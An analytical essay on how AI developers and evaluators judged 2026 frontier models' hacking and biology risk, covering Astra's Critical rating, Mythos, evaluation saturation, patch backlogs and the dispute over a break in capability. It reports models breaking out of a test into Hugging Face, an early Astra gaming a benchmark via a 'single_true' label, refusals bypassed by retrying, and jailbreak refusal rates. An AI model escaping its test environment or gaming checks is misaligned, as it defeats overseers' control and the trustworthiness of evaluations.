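Developers can't wait for an $11 million trial before each release, so they make decisions about biological risk without the results of one. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology as a precaution, while stating that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

Fourteen months later, OpenAI gave Astra the same rating in much the same way. Astra had passed three of the four thresholds, but OpenAI thought two of those three tests might be saturated and wrote that laboratory trials might still change its conclusion.

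Anthropic divides the risk differently, with a lower threshold for helping people with basic technical training make known weapons and a higher one for replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones. It said it was difficult to be fully confident about whether Mythos 5 had crossed the lower threshold, and treated the model as if it had. It concluded that the model had not crossed the higher one, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

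The evidence on the higher threshold was mixed. Three things suggested that the model had crossed it: the crop disease exercise, strong results in predicting the properties of harmless viruses, and experts' opinion that it was the strongest model they had evaluated. But the model had few original ideas and poor strategic judgement. Anthropic also could not test its biological designs before launch, so it did not know whether they would work. It gave the public a version with extra filters for advanced biology and kept the unfiltered one for vetted users. In September it found that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold either, and kept the same restrictions.

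This is sensible when one mistake would be so much worse than the other. If missing a dangerous model would be 1,000 times as bad as needlessly restricting a safe one (an invented ratio), restriction is the better choice whenever the chance of danger is above about one in 1,000. But a rating made on that basis is weak evidence of what a model can do. OpenAI gave the High ratings in biology because it could not rule out the danger, and it would probably have given the same ratings if the danger were small.

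Doubts about a model's hacking ability also arise, but they can be resolved much sooner. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. By 3 September, after Astra had broken into the browser and the operating system, OpenAI had replaced this with a definite finding. It is not obvious that two successes in OpenAI's own laboratory count as "many" critical systems. Still, four weeks of testing had produced demonstrated attacks, while OpenAI's precautionary rating in biology had gone unresolved for more than a year.

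### Where the contrast is weaker

Future hacking ability is still hard to predict. Testers can measure a model once it exists, but the best models of spring 2026 were well above the trend that AISI had drawn from earlier ones. Forecasts in biology have instead been too high. Experts and experienced forecasters who hadn't yet seen the results of Active Site's trial expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish.

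Predicting harm from ability is harder still. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters imagined a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The doubling is a guess that no experiment can check. Likewise, even a perfect measurement of hacking ability would not be enough to predict harm, which also depends on who attacks whom and how well the victims recover.

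How easily an ability can be measured also depends less on whether the task is hacking or biology than on whether it takes place on a computer or in the physical world. SecureBio has a test in which an agent rebuilds biological AI models from published papers, and a machine can score it about as easily as a hacking puzzle. A version of Astra without refusals reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic uses a test in which a model designs genetic sequences and predicts how well others will work, and it can compare the results with those of 57 human specialists. But that test relies on earlier laboratory measurements of real sequences, so tests like it take much more work to create than to run.

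Some laboratory work is also fairly easy to score. OpenAI tested whether AI could improve a common method for joining pieces of DNA, and chose that method partly because it has a clear measure of success and doesn't depend on living cells. Experiments like this may make biological ability easier to measure, especially if robots handle the materials. They would help least with the slow, messy tasks that most of Active Site's volunteers failed to complete.

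Some cybersecurity targets are also very hard to test. Testers can't download a bank's internal network, the habits of its security staff or the software in a secret military system the way they can download a browser. They have to build stand-ins, as biologists do, and AISI's stand-ins have so far lacked active defenders. Hacking tests therefore have the largest advantage over biological tests for public software and the smallest for well-guarded organisations, whose safety matters most in judging whether a new stage has begun.

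Hacking tests also stop being useful quickly. OpenAI has retired the capture-the-flag tasks and another test that it used for the High level, because both were saturated. SRE-Bench was new to OpenAI's evaluations in September, and Astra already solved 99.2% of it within four attempts. On ExploitBench, Astra got its perfect score even at the lowest reasoning effort, and OpenAI found direct evidence that memory had helped. In one task, Astra received a flaw and its patch but failed to write a working exploit. It then recalled a different published flaw from a later year and used it to take control.

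Biological question sets also stop being useful, but they are harder to replace. OpenAI could build a new version of ExploitBench from flaws disclosed in a single summer. For its new biological tests, it had to find scientists with unpublished experimental results. One of the older tests had also leaked part of its answer. The model was supposed to work out which of five proteins would bind to a target without knowing how many did, but some early versions of Astra inferred that only one did from a label in the test software containing "single_true".

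Machine scoring can fail in hacking tests too. A flag or a crash is good proof that something broke, but it may not show which flaw was responsible. OpenAI found that the public scoring program for SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in browser engines, could not reliably determine whether a model had found the intended flaw, so it added an AI agent to examine each solution.

Because hacking tests are realistic, they can cause harm themselves, unlike tests that only ask a model questions about viruses. A model that practises real attacks may attack something outside the test, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI now uses a version of ExploitGym that keeps the test environment offline throughout each run.

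## What a high test score leaves out

Most tests measure how well a model finds flaws, exploits them, or crosses a network that nobody is watching. An attacker also has to choose a victim and go unnoticed for long enough to turn access into money or disruption. The gang in the haulage example gets paid only if the firm can't send out its lorries and has no cheaper way to recover than paying.

### From an exploit to a ransom

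A ransomware gang has to choose a victim that can pay, can't stop work for long, and uses systems the gang can break into. Tests rarely include this choice, because the tester supplies the target.

According to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), exploits began 32% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, more than any other method. Phone calls that tricked staff accounted for 11%, access left over from an earlier break-in for 10%, and phishing emails for 6%. A model that wrote perfect exploits would speed up the most common method, but about two-thirds of these intrusions began in some other way.

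In 30% of ransomware attacks, the most common starting point was an earlier break-in by another group, which then handed over access to the group that carried out the extortion. The median hand-over time fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools as it breaks in. A gang that couldn't write exploits could therefore still carry out attacks by working with a group that already had access, so AI that writes exploits removes less of a barrier for such a gang than the test scores suggest.

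Once inside, attackers have to avoid discovery. Intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, and for 122 days in espionage cases. They also have to reach something the victim can't do without. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups now target backups and the systems that run many virtual machines at once, so that the victim must either pay or rebuild. A firm whose backups the attackers can't reach can refuse to pay. The damage depends partly on the victim's preparations, which no test of a model can measure. Finally, the gang has to negotiate, collect the money and launder it.

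### Which steps AI makes cheaper

Rodriguez and colleagues designed their framework to connect test scores with steps like these. They point out that a defender can't learn how to respond from a high score on a reverse-engineering puzzle. Their solution borrows from economists, who measure inflation by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods. The framework's basket contains typical attacks, such as phishing, malware and attacks with zero-days, and the researchers look for the bottlenecks in each. They then test how far a model lowers the cost of getting through those bottlenecks, and propose combining the results into one score that can give more weight to the most common or most serious attacks.

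The table applies this idea to the haulage gang, with invented numbers of working hours.

| Step | No AI | AI writes the exploit | AI does all the hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a victim | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Getting in | 80 | 1 | 1 |
| Crossing the network and disabling backups | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| Negotiating and laundering | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 160 | 81 | 40 |

In the middle column, AI makes the break-in 80 times faster, but the whole attack still takes about half as long as before. In the last column, negotiating and laundering take up three-quarters of the remaining time. Even a perfect hacking model could then save the gang only another ten hours.

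Hours are a poor measure when the gang lacks a necessary skill. If no member can write an exploit and the gang can't get access from anyone else, the attack is impossible without AI and takes 81 hours with it. Rodriguez and colleagues list the bottlenecks for malware attacks, which include ransomware, as writing the program, delivering it, hiding it, keeping it running and controlling it remotely. They leave out collecting the ransom, which could become the main limit once the other steps are easy.

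When researchers tested Gemini 2.0 Flash in early 2025, it was best at hiding. It solved 40% of the challenges on avoiding detection and attribution, 30% on developing malware, 11% on gathering information, and only 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. They thought this was partly because the hiding tasks usually didn't require a long series of error-free commands. They also warned that other testers were paying too little attention to evasion. Since then, the most visible progress has been in exploitation, which was that model's weakest skill.

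### An evasion score that barely moved

Irregular tests evasion separately, in a suite of 22 short challenges covering three areas. The table shows the average success rates of two OpenAI models.

| Area | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once. Because it never failed in the other two areas, the two it never solved must have been evasion challenges. Its 52% average on evasion includes those two zeros, so there must have been at least five evasion challenges. If there were seven, for example, Astra would have averaged 73% on the five it could solve. Its evasion score therefore combines challenges it often solved with others it never did. A set this small could also miss a moderate improvement.

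The result suggests that a model can get much better at breaking into systems without getting much better at avoiding detection. AISI has described hacking ability as a by-product of general progress in AI, but evasion seems to be a partial exception. A high exploit score therefore doesn't mean that a model is equally good at every other step of an attack.

The score is the share of attempts that succeeded under test conditions. It does not mean that defenders would catch Astra about half the time, because real organisations differ widely in what they notice. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes an exercise in which the institute let several models attack a copy of its own research platform, with the same monitoring as the real one. A basic commercial alert system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced system correctly flagged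 some of it.

Some attackers also have little need to hide. A spy who wants to read a ministry's email for months must stay hidden throughout, but an extortionist may need only a few hours. The FBI found that the ARTEX kit was noisy but often too fast for defenders to stop. A flat evasion score is therefore more reassuring about long espionage campaigns than about extortion. Even so, intelligence services have experts who can handle evasion themselves.

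### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws and write patches, but finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes it. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Carlini and colleagues wrote that over 99% of the vulnerabilities they had found with it were still unpatched.

On 2 November, the count that Anthropic keeps for open-source software stood as follows.

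| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them, or less than 2% of all candidate flaws. Many candidates haven't been checked and some will turn out to be false alarms, so the second figure makes the backlog look somewhat worse than it is. Still, the share of findings left unpatched has hardly fallen since April, because the models kept adding new findings.

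VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts even fewer fixes, 217 in total and only 15 since September. That count comes from Anthropic's public ledger, which lists about a fifth of the candidates. It is probably too low, since VulnCheck itself has tracked 442 officially recorded vulnerabilities that it attributes to Anthropic. VulnCheck also criticises the more than 1,600 findings marked as duplicates. Duplicates waste the time of whoever has to read the reports, but users are just as safe if somebody else has already fixed the flaw.

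Too few people are available to check and fix the flaws that AI finds. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement in October that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Maintainers, many of them volunteers, are also short of time. In May, Anthropic reported that some had asked it to send reports more slowly, and that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch.

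Companies that fix their own code are much faster than open-source maintainers. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning tool for businesses, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November. The open-source count is therefore a poor measure of defenders' overall progress, though it is a better measure for the shared components that almost every company's software depends on.

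Maintainers will also have less time to fix serious flaws before they are made public. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* cuts the default deadline from 90 days to 30 for reports made from January 2027, with a possible 14-day extension for maintainers who are making progress. A shorter deadline makes sense if attackers are likely to find the same flaw soon, but if a project can't produce a patch in time, the public will learn about the flaw before it is fixed.

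### Exploits within hours of a patch

A security patch shows attackers where the flaw was, so they can try to exploit it before users receive the fix. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how quickly Anthropic's models could do this in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*. They gave each model 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, along with versions of the engine from before and after each fix, but no internet access. Mythos Preview wrote its first working exploit in just under an hour, and exploits for eight of the 18 flaws within about 12 hours. These fixes appeared in Mozilla's public code a median of 19 days before the release that delivered them to users.

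The researchers then tried 21 flaws in the core of Windows. Its source code is secret, so the model had to compare compiled programs, which are far harder to read. In eight cases, Mythos Preview turned an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. No other model they tested did this even once. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of those, and it gained full control through one rated unlikely.

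The Windows exploits are useful only to someone who already has an account on the machine, and the Firefox exploits attacked the browser's engine running outside the browser. As Xiao and colleagues say, an attacker would still have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But writing the exploit used to take time that defenders relied on. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware spread 59 days after Microsoft released the patch that would have stopped it.

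Most organisations patch far more slowly than this. Verizon found that the median time to fully patch a vulnerability rose from 32 days to 43, CyberScoop reports. In 2025, organisations completely fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be used by attackers, down from 38% a year earlier.

Suppose a firm takes 43 days to install a patch. If attackers need 30 days to build an exploit, the firm is exposed to it for 13 days. If they need one day, the firm is exposed for 42 days, more than three times as long, even though it patches as quickly as before. To cut its exposure back to 13 days, it would have to install the patch within 14 days.

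Real attacks have sped up much less than the laboratory results suggest they could. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers 495 vulnerabilities that attackers were first known to have exploited in the first half of 2026. The median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80, but the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication was about 200, roughly the same as in the two previous years. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3%, which is close to the rate for all flaws.

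These figures stop at the end of June, before Google found exploit_agent. Google's count runs to August and shows exploited n-days more than doubling. Much of that increase may have come in the summer, or the two companies may count different things. An attacker who can already break into machines that have gone unpatched for a year also has little reason to hurry.

Mandiant's figure seems to contradict Garrity's. According to Kutscher, the mean time to exploit a vulnerability in 2025 was minus seven days, so exploitation came on average a week before the patch. But a mean can be negative even when most exploits come after the patch. For example, if attackers exploit one flaw 107 days before its patch and four others 18 days after theirs, the mean is (−107 + 4 × 18) / 5 = −7 days, while the median is plus 18. Mandiant's figure is therefore a reminder that zero-days were a serious problem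 before AI could find them easily.

### What attackers can get hold of

The highest scores usually belong to models that most attackers can't freely use. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and OpenAI tested Astra's hacking ability with more access than ordinary users get. Criminals do use commercial models, sometimes by lying about their purpose, but developers can watch for misuse and close those accounts.

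Nobody can do this with an open-weight model once it is public. AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on hacking. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on self-contained tasks and almost seven on simulated networks. On tasks that GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. Safeguards hardly hindered the testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past this by trying again a few times. Users can also retrain an open-weight model so that it stops refusing.

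Restricting access to a model therefore only delays the risk, because it doesn't stop another developer from building one just as good. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that these companies could release theirs without safeguards. A few months gives defenders enough time to install existing patches, even at the median pace of 43 days, but not enough to clear Anthropic's open-source backlog at the present rate. Maintainers patched 629 flaws in roughly seven months, or about 90 a month, and at that pace the 4,458 others already reported would take about four years. The pace may well rise, since many of the reports are recent.

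The gap of four to seven months is not a reliable guide to when open-weight models will match the newest closed ones, because AISI measured it against closed models that predate the much larger advance of April 2026.

The July test of Kimi K3 by AISI and CAISI suggests that the hardest skills may take longer to match. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the leading American models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench and achieved arbitrary code execution on 20 of its 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 averaged 32.2% and achieved it on none. A version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners already had in April had achieved it on 18. By late July, Kimi K3 had therefore lagged on this skill for more than three months, and there was no way to tell how much longer the lag would last.

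The gap could also be smaller than AISI's estimate, because its testers made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models. Developers' choices also affect the gap. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot announced in October that it had reduced the offensive hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish. If that reduction persists after users retrain the model, open-weight models could fall further behind in hacking than in other skills.

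The lag behind the strongest models hardly matters any more to owners of weakly protected machines. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack on a small company network once in ten attempts, and an attacker with a long list of such companies doesn't need the best model. The lag gives the most protection to hardened targets, which only the strongest models can threaten.

### Longer runs, better tools and skilled users

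Other omissions make scores too low. Xiao and colleagues gave each attempt three million tokens, a small fraction of the 100 million at which the best models were still making progress on AISI's simulated networks. They also kept their Windows scaffold deliberately minimal, with little more than a text editor, a command line and standard analysis tools. A well-funded attacker could build a better scaffold and let it run for weeks.

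Most tests also leave the model entirely on its own, which is a good way to find out whether an amateur could succeed without an expert but a poor way to estimate what an expert could do with the model's help. If an agent completes only 30% of its attacks because of one hard step, a specialist taking over that step could raise the figure to nearly 100%, and might need only a few minutes per attack. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign worked in much this way, with Claude working for hours between their decisions.

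AISI's exercise on its own platform shows what such a partnership can find. Staff used the models in three ways: to review source code, to probe the system as autonomous agents, and to work alongside a security researcher who approved each action. They assumed the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access. Both the autonomous agents and the researcher working with a model found a chain of five steps that gave access to other users' data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed this route, which one model found for less than £150 in tokens.

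The agents could find this route on their own, so the exercise doesn't prove that finding it took a person and a model together. Expertise helped most clearly in judging the results. Reviewing the source code produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many were exaggerated or impossible to exploit, and only engineers who knew the system well could sort them out. As a result, the method that was easiest to start took the most staff time. An outside attacker wouldn't know the system nearly as well, but could try the reported flaws one by one to see which worked.

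## Whether the risk has changed in kind: the judgements and the arguments

People who have followed this evidence closely still disagree about whether cyber risk has entered a new stage. Their judgements are also evidence, because some of them have worked with unreleased models or seen unpublished exploits. A judgement is stronger evidence when the person could easily have reached a different one. Another announcement from a company that calls every new model a breakthrough adds little, as does another dismissal from a critic who dismisses them all. Agreement is also weaker evidence when everyone has relied on the same experiment.

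### How OpenAI came to rate Astra Critical

After a few days of testing Astra, which was still in development, OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. This committed it to very little, since a company can say the same of any strong model it hasn't finished testing. Its actions are more informative. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security rules, and it had monitors check every use of the model as an agent, even during training. It had already stopped some training for two weeks, after its models broke into Hugging Face in July, and it held back one large run until 28 August.

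On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had met the threshold. It cited the perfect score on ExploitBench and the newer test built from that summer's flaws, but the evidence that best matched the threshold's wording came from two long experiments, one on a browser and one on an operating system.

Astra worked without the ideas, hints about where to look and warnings about dead ends that human researchers normally give an agent. According to OpenAI, the model had a goal, the target's source code, standard analysis tools, web access and up to 64 subagents, which are further agents it could run in parallel. The browser attack took 41 hours, so the subagents could have done up to 2,624 hours of work, more than most people do in a year.

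Astra broke out of the browser and took full control of the operating system. OpenAI's September announcement says that Astra combined several flaws in the second attack, but the system card, published two days later, says that it found several and used one. If one flaw was enough, the attack was simpler than the announcement suggests, though Astra still had to find that flaw in a hardened system.

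OpenAI doesn't say which of its two Critical conditions Astra met. Its summary, that Astra can exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step", matches the condition about zero-days. The other condition concerns complete attacks with novel strategies, and OpenAI hasn't described any such attack on a well-defended organisation.

Two targets are limited evidence for the word "many". Even in a random sample, two successes out of two wouldn't rule out a true success rate as low as 22%. OpenAI also mentions "several" such evaluations but describes only these two, which may be the best results. Still, a model that could break into 22% of the world's hardened critical systems would threaten a great many of them, so the rating doesn't depend on a high success rate.

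OpenAI had reasons both to rate Astra Critical and to avoid doing so. The rating meant delays, expensive monitoring and, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* notes, safeguards that would stop some legitimate defensive work. But it also brought publicity, and the remaining delay was short, since OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing the rating. The details OpenAI gave deserve more trust than the rating itself, partly because OpenAI included the embarrassing fact that Astra's first success was against a browser build that lacked some of the usual protections.

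A criminal would also have to get past Astra's refusals. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to trick a model into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. About one request in twelve got past Astra's training, and in normal use those requests would then face OpenAI's other safeguards.

### Whether Irregular's result contradicts OpenAI's

The security firm Irregular also tested Astra and wrote that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI included this limit in the same system card as its Critical finding, so it evidently saw no contradiction between the two.

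Taken literally, OpenAI's condition and Irregular's result do not conflict. The condition requires success against many hardened systems, and in Irregular's tests Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest band, Elite. If Astra could break into one hardened system in five, it would still fail on all seven of a random selection about 21% of the time. If it could break into half of them, that would happen less than 1% of the time. Irregular's result is therefore strong evidence that Astra cannot break into most hardened systems, but weak evidence that it cannot break into many.

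Luck is unlikely to explain the difference between the two sets of results, however. If the nine targets had been equally hard and Astra had broken into two of them, the chance that both were OpenAI's would have been only 1 in 36. The difference more probably comes from the tests themselves. Irregular put challenges in the Elite band because it expected them to be the hardest, and it gave the model no access to the public internet. OpenAI supplied source code and web access, and let a large team of agents work for more than a day. Irregular doesn't say how much computing its own attempts used.

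The two findings would conflict only if Irregular had tested the same products, with the same protections and similar effort, and Astra had failed. Neither company names the products it tested, so outsiders can't check. The simplest reading is that Astra can break into some hardened systems when it has a lot of time and help from other agents, but still can't break into harder ones. Irregular needs AI companies' cooperation to test models before release, so its caveat about its partner's main claim is more believable than praise would be.

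### 2026 as a break

Those who see 2026 as a break mostly date it to Claude Mythos Preview in April. According to Fox's *5 Takes on Mythos*, Anthropic called the model a "step-change" in offensive ability. Google placed the break in November, when it announced the era of autonomous attacks along with its discovery of exploit_agent. Anthropic's best argument is that its older models could find flaws but seldom turned them into working attacks, while Mythos Preview did so repeatedly.

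Some support comes from companies that didn't make the model. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a security specialist with a background in penetration testing, cites XBOW, an AI security company. XBOW called Mythos Preview "a major advance" at spotting possible flaws, especially from source code, but thought the cheaper GPT-5.5 was probably the better choice for most work. The essay also describes an experiment in which Semgrep, a seller of code-scanning tools, gave older models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the files that contained the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None of them found either flaw, and they still mostly failed when Semgrep pointed to the right function.

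Anthropic benefits from sounding alarming, but it also gave up possible sales by restricting the model. Fox doubts that a company in fierce competition would forgo the income from such an enormous investment just to get attention. Schneier (2026) argues in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI* that the model was very expensive to run and that Anthropic didn't seem to have the resources for a general release. If he is right, the restriction cost Anthropic little and is weak evidence of how worried it was. His point doesn't affect Semgrep's measurements or the ExploitBench results.

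Other endorsements came from people who relied only on Anthropic's account. The developer Simon Willison, who has no stake in the model's success, judged the restriction necessary in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026). But he wrote on the day of the announcement, so he was assessing Anthropic's report rather than the model.

Governments have no AI models to sell and may know of undisclosed attacks. In June, the security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was months away from reshaping cyber threats, according to CyberScoop's *A builder’s view of the AI arms race*. They still placed the change in the future, more than two months after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview.

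### Steady progress across a line

The writer Scott Alexander gives the clearest argument against a sudden change, in a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Mythos #3*. In his example, an AI starts with an IQ of 100 and gains one point a year. On a test where every task requires an IQ of 120, it would score zero for almost twenty years and then jump to 100%. Counts of completed attacks on simulated networks can make steady progress look sudden in the same way. Alexander points instead to scores on Cybench, which rose from 17% to 100% over eighteen months.

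Mowshowitz accepts the logic but thinks it offers little comfort, because the tasks that matter are sometimes those above a certain difficulty. A burglar who can open 19 of a vault's 20 locks gets nothing until he can open the last one. Mowshowitz also doubts that progress was entirely steady. He thinks Mythos Preview is about as capable as one would expect given its larger size and the time since earlier models, but that the renewed ability to train larger models was itself a break in the trend.

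Fox calls the result a "dangerous threshold effect". Others say that older models could already do all this, but Fox replies that if an ability counts as old because some model had it four months earlier, that alone shows how fast the field is moving.

IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* reports that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its confirmed exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025, and to 20 hours by April 2026. The last figure is hard to trust as evidence of a sudden break. A flaw disclosed in March could appear in an April count only if attackers had already exploited it, so the count missed flaws that would be exploited later. If the count groups flaws by disclosure date, the newest average will always look short. VulnCheck's median of 80 days avoids this problem because it groups flaws by when attackers first used them.

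Bruce Schneier, whom critics of Anthropic often cite, wrote six months before Mythos Preview that AI agents were hacking computers and that this would "change everything" (*Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, 2025). In April, his *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (2026) called the announcement "very much a PR play" but said that those who were panicking were right about the problem. He thought the decisive change might have happened six months earlier, might just have happened, or might be six months away. According to the Berkman Klein Center's (2026) summary, his essay with Barath Raghavan described Mythos Preview as one of a series of incremental steps. Schneier and Raghavan expected defenders to win eventually, perhaps after "a few years of constant hacks".

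Schneier hasn't reversed himself since, though his emphasis has moved from Anthropic's publicity to what governments should do. His *Essays in the Category "Computer and Information Security"* includes a July article which argues that attempts to control these models are futile and that policy should turn to defence. In a November article in the same collection, he discusses a week of failures at Microsoft, several banks and the US aviation regulator. Many people suspected a cyberattack, and he told them there hadn't been one. His restraint in that case is a reason to take his warnings seriously. He may have an interest of his own, however, because *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* reports, on the basis of LinkedIn, that he apparently advises AISLE, Anthropic's rival in finding flaws.

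### An overstated change

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed the "Mythos drama" as "BS from self-delusion" on 9 April, NewsX reports. He had earlier accused Anthropic of using dubious studies of AI attacks to win rules that would shut out open models (The Decoder, *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*). LeCun has long championed open models, and his new company, AMI Labs, is pursuing a different kind of AI.

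He has kept his general view. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he later told the VivaTech conference that language models offer no path to human-level intelligence, though he accepted that they are superhuman at some coding. Even if he is right about intelligence, the fear of hacking may not be a delusion, because writing exploits is a kind of coding.

Stanislav Fort makes a more detailed case, based on experiments. He holds that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model", meaning that rivals would struggle most to copy the expertise in the software around the model. He argues that a thousand adequate detectives who look everywhere will find more flaws than one brilliant detective who has to guess where to look.

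Critics objected that Fort had shown his small models exactly where to look. In response, AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that a simple scanner, which needs no such help, repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw using very small models. Semgrep's failure with much stronger models doesn't disprove this, because its prompts were plainer. The contrast even supports Fort's claim that the system matters. But AISLE has not claimed that its scanner found the subtler OpenBSD flaw.

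Fort concedes more about exploits. The FreeBSD attack needed more than 1,000 bytes of instructions, but the flaw left room for only about 304, so Mythos Preview split them across 15 separate requests. None of Fort's models produced this solution, though several proposed other methods, which he didn't test. He wrote that such creative engineering really set a model like Mythos Preview apart. He is no less confident about finding flaws. In September, his *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* reported six new vulnerabilities in curl within days of both companies' tools finding nothing more there.

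Other sceptics add less independent evidence than one might expect from their number, because much of the sceptical case in April relied on one experiment by AISLE, a company with a competing product. Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype* lists findings from the head of Hugging Face, from Fort and from Schneier, but one of his readers pointed out that the head of Hugging Face was only passing on AISLE's experiment. Schneier's April post also cites the experiment, and LeCun was replying to a post by AISLE, according to Telecomlive. Marcus acknowledged in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos* that he hadn't been able to try the model.

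Newport argues that Mythos Preview's improvement is solid but incremental, because it beat Opus 4.6 on CyberGym by only about 16 percentage points. But that gain cut failures by half, and CyberGym doesn't test developing exploits, where Mythos Preview improved most.

The argument from spending is stronger. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* reports that Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, more than in the previous 15 months together. The earlier average was therefore below about 28 a month. Mythos Preview found 271 of the April bugs, and the other 152 were still at least five times the earlier monthly average. People were clearly searching much harder, and with other tools as well, so the new model can't explain the whole rise.

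Some sceptics accept that the models have improved but think the real obstacles lie elsewhere. IAPS cites a survey of 150 organisations that run industrial equipment, only 15% of which installed patches at least once a month. Attackers can break into organisations that patch slowly without finding new flaws. IAPS also reports that, in early 2026, a single attacker used AI against nine Mexican government organisations and took hundreds of millions of citizens' records in under two months. This happened around the time of the supposed break or before it, so it fits the view that older models were already dangerous. It fits much less well with the view that AI makes little difference to attackers.

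### The positions and the three changes in kind

These views are easier to tell apart by what they imply about the three changes that could mark a new stage than by a general argument about hype. The table lists those implications.

| Change | A break in 2026 | Steady progress across a line | An overstated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No step needs an expert | The newest models can already find and exploit flaws alone | One step after another stops needing an expert | Experts still matter, but their skill now sits in the scaffold |
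| Computing limits attacks, instead of skill | This follows soon after attackers get such models | Attacks surge once a break-in costs less than it earns | Collecting ransoms and choosing victims remain the limits |
| Hardened targets fall to zero-days | This has begun, at least in the laboratory | A few targets fall first, and more with each model | Defenders with the same tools find most flaws first |

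To tell a sudden jump in ability from steady progress, testers would give an older and a newer model the same scaffold and spending limit, then score partial progress as well as complete successes. If the older model got most of the way through the tasks it failed, the apparent jump would come from counting only complete successes. Results so far differ by skill. Mythos Preview's modest lead over Opus 4.6 in causing ordinary crashes looks like steady progress, but its lead in building exploits does not, because extra time in ExploitGym hardly helped the older model.

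This comparison can't settle whether the danger is overstated, because both of the other views predict more harm. The most useful evidence on that question would be what happens after attackers get a model as good as Mythos Preview without safeguards. If many people with no record of hacking then began to carry out complete intrusions, skill would no longer be the obstacle. If attackers also began to use zero-days to breach well-patched organisations, the third change would be happening outside the laboratory. If the number of intrusions stayed flat, that would support the sceptics who think the obstacles lie elsewhere, unless defenders had used the same models to keep up.

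Fort's version needs a different test, because he doesn't deny that AI can find serious flaws. If the essential expertise lies in the system around the model, amateurs should do badly with a strong model and a plain scaffold, and much better with a specialist's system. That result would do little to reassure defenders, since anyone can copy software, and AISLE has published its simple scanner for free.
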